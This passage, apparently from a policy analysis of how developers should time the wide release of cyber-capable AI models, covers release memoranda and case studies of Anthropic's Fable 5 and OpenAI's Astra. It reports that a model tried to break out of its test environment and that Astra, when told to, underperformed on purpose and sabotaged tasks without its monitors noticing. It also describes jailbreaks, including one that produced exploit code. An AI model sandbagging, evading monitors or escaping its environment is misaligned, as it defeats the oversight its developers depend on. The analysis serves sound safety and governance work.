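| 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 5.9 months |

The first three months of delay add 2.4 months of protection, while the whole second year adds only about three weeks. After a rival has published a model, further delay may mainly hurt defenders who would have preferred the withheld one. Commey similarly argues that when a state attacker already has a substitute, restricting a model no longer denies the attacker the capability but can still deny defenders a useful tool. A model that a company can run itself is especially useful in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to analyze the attack on its systems.

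A developer can have good reasons to delay despite competition. A rival's release weakens the case for delay only if the rival's model is a real substitute for the capability the developer would release. If the rival's model needs 64 accelerators and the developer's runs on a laptop, publishing the developer's model would still help many attackers who can't run the rival's. The claim that rivals will publish anyway is also a forecast, and a developer that wants to publish has a motive to believe it.

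The expectation that other developers will soon release similar models can be self-fulfilling. If several developers each publish their weights early for this reason, attackers get the capability sooner than if all of them had waited. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, shortened how long any American company could hold back a comparable model.

Developers sometimes follow each other in holding models back. After OpenAI held back GPT-2, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases. In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, nobody had published a model of its full size, although several groups could have. That restraint ended within months, and it came from a small community of researchers with much less money at stake than today's companies have. The episode shows that a rival's release date can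 depend on what the developer does, but a developer in 2026 would need specific evidence, such as a commitment from the rival, before counting on the same response.

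## Setting the conditions for wide release

A developer that holds a model back has to decide what will end the delay. It can set a release date, list the repairs that defenders must finish first, or widen access in stages and go back a stage if something goes wrong.

### Release on a fixed date

A fixed release date is easy to check and lets defenders know how long they have, but it arrives even if they haven't used the time. If Anthropic had promised in April 2026 to release Mythos Preview to everyone after seven months, maintainers would by then have patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them.

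A release date can also be too late. If attackers can download an equivalent model after two months, the last four months of a six-month delay may mainly keep the tool from defenders who weren't selected for early access.

A developer can avoid both problems by setting a date for a review instead of a release. On that date, the developer would have to publish what defenders have repaired and decide whether to release the model, wait longer, or change who has access.

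### Release when repairs are in place

Commey recommends tying a defenders-first release to concrete milestones, such as tested patches, protected assets, coverage of open-source components, and support for organizations that couldn't otherwise install a fix. Milestones measure what the delay is supposed to achieve, but defenders may not reach them in time. If a developer waits for both the software vendor that needs 90 days on average and the plant operator that needs 18 months, it will delay its release by a little over 18 months on average. If attackers need 5.5 months on average to find a substitute for the model, then in about four cases out of five they will have one before both defenders are ready.

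Some milestones move further away as defenders find more flaws. Suppose a developer promises to release its model once maintainers have patched 90% of the flaws reported to them. Reports from Anthropic's open-source scan arrived so much faster than repairs that this milestone would still have been far off in November. The developer could instead use a fixed list, such as the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, which is a reachable milestone but leaves out any flaws found later.

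A developer that wants to release a model can also redefine the milestone. "Patched" might mean that a model has written a repair, that a maintainer has accepted it, or that hospitals are running it. When OpenAI finished its Linux project, all 948 flaws met the first definition, but only 61 met the second. The developer should therefore choose the definition before the work starts, and should normally count a flaw as patched only once hospitals are running the repair.

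Defenders with early access may have a reason to miss the milestone. A security company that can use a model its competitors lack may want the restriction to last, so someone else should check whether the work is done.

### Release in stages that can be reversed

With hosted access, a developer can admit a few hundred organizations, then a few thousand, and then the public, and can return to an earlier stage if misuse rises. This rule makes it easiest to recover from a wrong forecast about defenders.

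But withdrawing the model doesn't remove exploits that criminals have already built with it, or models that rivals have trained on its answers. If the last stage is publishing the weights, the developer can't reverse it at all.

A stage can also become hard to reverse because customers depend on it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June, the company complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people." Whether or not Anthropic was right about that order, a company would find it painful to withdraw such a widely used model voluntarily. Before the stage begins, while few customers would be affected, the company should decide which events would trigger a withdrawal and give someone the authority to act on them.

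A developer can combine the rules by using milestones to decide when to widen access, dates to force reviews, and reversible stages to limit the damage from mistakes. This works only if the developer writes the conditions down.

### What a release memorandum should contain

Commey suggests that a developer record its reasoning in a release memorandum. The developer would name the period under consideration and the groups affected, estimate each group's chance of getting the capability with and without the release, give the evidence for these estimates, and list the events that would make it reconsider the decision. The table shows an example memorandum for an invented hosted model that finds flaws in hospital software. Selected defenders have had the model since January, and the developer wants to release it widely in July.

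| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Period | Two years from July |
| Attackers | A hostile state, ransomware gangs and casual criminals |
| Attackers' substitutes | The state probably has one; gangs could use an open model expected in June; casual criminals have none |
| Defenders | Three software vendors and 400 hospitals |
| Defenders' substitutes | Vendors can buy a rival's model; most hospitals lack the staff to use one |
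| Protection promised | Repairs for 120 listed flaws, installed, and a second login step for remote access |
| Who delivers it, and when | A named manager at each vendor by March; each hospital's head of IT by June |
| Evidence | Vendors' records of which version each hospital is running |
| Independent check | An auditor visits 100 hospitals chosen at random and repeats the attacks |
| Events that reopen the decision | A missed deadline, a comparable open model, or a reliable way around the safeguards |
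| Financial interest | Expected revenue from releasing in July and from waiting until January |

The entries on substitutes show whom the delay holds back. In this example, the delay does little to hold back the state, which probably already has an equivalent model, but it keeps this one from casual criminals. If the gangs get their open model in June as expected, the developer has to explain what a delay beyond July would achieve.

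The independent check can be inexpensive. If an auditor visits 100 randomly chosen hospitals and finds the repairs running in 60, the true share is probably between about 50% and 70%. That result would be enough to reject a claim that nearly all the hospitals are ready. The auditor should choose the hospitals, because a vendor would be tempted to suggest its best customers.

Commey lists four events that should trigger a review before the next generation of models: new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections. These events can support different decisions. A failure to deploy protections is a reason to wait, while new foreign weights may make waiting pointless or may mean that defenders need more help immediately. The memorandum should therefore commit the developer to a review by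 a set deadline, but not to a particular decision.

It should also define vague terms such as a "way around the safeguards." Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do something its safeguards should block. The scale considers how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people can find it. Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A developer could decide in advance what score would make it restrict access again.

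### A claim that hardening will halve losses

Suppose a developer estimates that attackers would use its model to cause 100 units of loss after wide release. The developer's release threshold is 60 units, but it claims that hardening will halve the losses to 50, so the model passes.

The memorandum breaks this claim down by who has to do the work. Vendors' software carries 60% of the expected loss, and the systems of slow operators carry the other 40%. With a six-month head start, the vendors have a 0.62 chance of finishing before attackers catch up and the operators have a 0.18 chance. The credit that the developer can support is:

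Credit = 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.18) = 0.222

That is about 22%, not 50%. The expected loss is about 78 units, and the model fails.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- A defense that is ready in time halves the loss from its part of the system, and one that is late has no effect.
- Every fix works.
- The 60:40 split is correct, and attackers don't change targets when one becomes harder to attack.
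- Attackers need 5.5 months on average to find a substitute.

The assumption that attackers won't change targets is doubtful, since a gang that can't break into a vendor's software may attack a water company instead. Hardening by the vendors prevents 18.6 units of loss on average. If half of that loss shifts to the operators, the total credit falls to about 13%.

| Case | Credit | Expected loss |
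|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | 50% | 50 |
| Adjusted for the chance of finishing in time | 22% | 78 |
| As above, but half the loss prevented at vendors moves to operators | 13% | 87 |

Assuming that late defenses have no effect is too pessimistic if the developer is looking two years ahead. A repair that arrives in month nine would still prevent losses in the remaining fifteen months. The developer can count those prevented losses, but it has to say when the repair will arrive and count only losses prevented after that date.

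The developer can also use the same figures to set a milestone. Once an auditor confirms that the vendors have finished in time, the developer can count the full 30 units of credit for their part without relying on a forecast. That leaves 70 units, which is still above the threshold. Protecting operators who carry half of the remaining 40 units would remove another 10, so the developer could release the model when all the vendors and half of the operators, measured by expected loss, are protected.

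### What the developer earns from each choice

The developer making this calculation has money at stake. Commey describes its interest with a simple formula:

Company's gain = profit − *χ* × harm

*χ* is the share of the harm that the company itself bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 10%. If release would bring 30 units of extra profit and cause 100 units of harm, the company would bear 10 units of that harm and come out 20 units ahead, although the harm is far larger than the profit. If release would instead reduce the company's profit by 5 units and help defenders prevent 40 units of harm, the company would gain only 4 units from the reduction in harm, so it would keep the model restricted.

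A company that hosts its models can earn money from restricted and wide release at once by selling a restricted version to defenders and a safeguarded version to everyone else. Anthropic charged less than half as much per token for Fable 5, which anyone could buy, as for Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 still cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Supporting defenders can also help the business, since free credits may turn a water company into a paying customer.

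None of this shows that a company's safety judgment is wrong. But readers of the memorandum should be able to see how much revenue depends on that judgment, and whoever estimates defenders' readiness shouldn't earn a bonus from the release.

### Why Anthropic released Fable 5

Anthropic said from the beginning, in April, that before it released a model like Mythos Preview to the public, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. It didn't set a release date or require a certain number of repairs first. On 22 May it wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June that it and other developers had "yet to develop" them.

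Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and announced that its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release." Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

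As evidence for its confidence, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty program had turned up no universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. However, the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic expected that nobody could prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did large-scale damage.

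Hardened software was not one of the conditions. Anthropic praised Glasswing for helping defenders secure critical software, but it didn't argue that enough flaws had been fixed to make the release safe. That argument would have been hard to make, because less than three weeks earlier, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported from its open-source scan.

Anthropic's rule was therefore a milestone for its own safeguards, and it hadn't published in advance what would count as meeting it. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards, and outside groups had spent weeks testing them. But a hospital that read the 2 June announcement had little reason to expect a public release seven days later.

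Anthropic released Mythos 5 to defenders on the same day, for a different reason. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing members could use it for security work. Anthropic relied on choosing who could use the model to keep it from attackers.

Rivals' progress played a smaller part. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It presented this as a reason for defenders to hurry, not as a reason to release its own model. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, so competition may have affected the timing, but it didn't cite competition as a justification in its announcement.

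### How the June release was reversed

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

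At this point Anthropic did compare itself with its rivals, arguing that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". It later tested other models on the flaw from the Amazon report, and all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is a good argument that the reported jailbreak added little danger, but it doesn't show that attackers could already get the full abilities of Mythos 5 from other models. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the best model in the world at cybersecurity.

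Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the intervening work as ensuring the model was aligned with US interests. Repairing other people's software was again not part of the public explanation.

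The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, and that a badly targeted withdrawal hurts defenders. Glasswing members lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Some US organizations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including foreign members. A plan for reversing a stage should specify whose access ends first, so that a hospital's security team doesn't lose its tools because of a problem with the public version.

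In September, Anthropic loosened one restriction with Fable 5.1 by letting ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in source code. This was a new stage of release, even though the public already had access to the model line, and it deserved its own entry in a memorandum.

### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI also set its conditions in terms of its own controls. In August it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Work could resume when it met those requirements, rather than on a set date. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the company declined that day to give a release date. The release began two days later.

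OpenAI gave evidence about misuse by customers and harmful actions by the model itself. When testers tried to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and the opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

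OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI judged that better alignment and other protections still made the release acceptable. A reviewer could reasonably ask OpenAI to name an event that would reopen this decision, such as the first case of Astra evading a monitor without being told to.

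Hardened software was not a stated condition for releasing Astra either. OpenAI's 1 September announcement and safety overview do not require defenders to have repaired anything first, though OpenAI called helping defenders a central part of its safety approach and announced its $1 billion program for them on the day of the release. Most defenders also had to wait for Astra's advanced cyber abilities, which OpenAI gave to a small group of testers before extending them through Daybreak Blue.

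OpenAI also did not justify the release in those documents by pointing to rivals. In August, it warned in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that such capabilities were spreading and that defenders had less and less time to prepare. But like Anthropic with its forecast, OpenAI was arguing for giving defenders access sooner.

| Release | Hardened software | New safeguards in the model | Rivals' progress |
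|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, to the public | Not a condition | Main stated reason | Used to defend the release after the government's order |
| Mythos 5, to Glasswing members | Not a condition | Some lifted; access depended on vetting | A reason to help defenders |
| Astra, to the public | Not a condition | Main stated reason, with alignment and monitoring | A reason to help defenders |

### When hardening should be a condition

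Both companies chose milestones they could reach themselves, which is convenient for them but also makes sense for a hosted model whose safeguards work. In the example of the 100 units of loss, suppose safeguards stop 95%. The remaining loss is 5 units before any credit for hardening, 2.5 with the developer's claimed credit of 50%, and 3.9 with the supportable 22%. The model passes its threshold of 60 even without that credit, so the developer doesn't need to rely on a forecast about hospitals.

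The 95% figure is invented, and the result depends on it. If someone finds a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop only 20% of the loss, 80 units remain. The supportable credit reduces this to about 62, just above the threshold, while the claimed credit would reduce it to 40. A developer that relies on safeguards should therefore still record how much defenders have repaired, because that determines the damage if the safeguards fail.

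If attackers can remove the safeguards altogether, as skilled ones can with open weights, the loss returns to 78 units with the supportable credit for future defenses. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore can't use a milestone about its own classifiers in place of hardening. It should wait until an independent check shows that enough of the promised repairs are running, or show that attackers already have an equivalent model and that its own release would add little.
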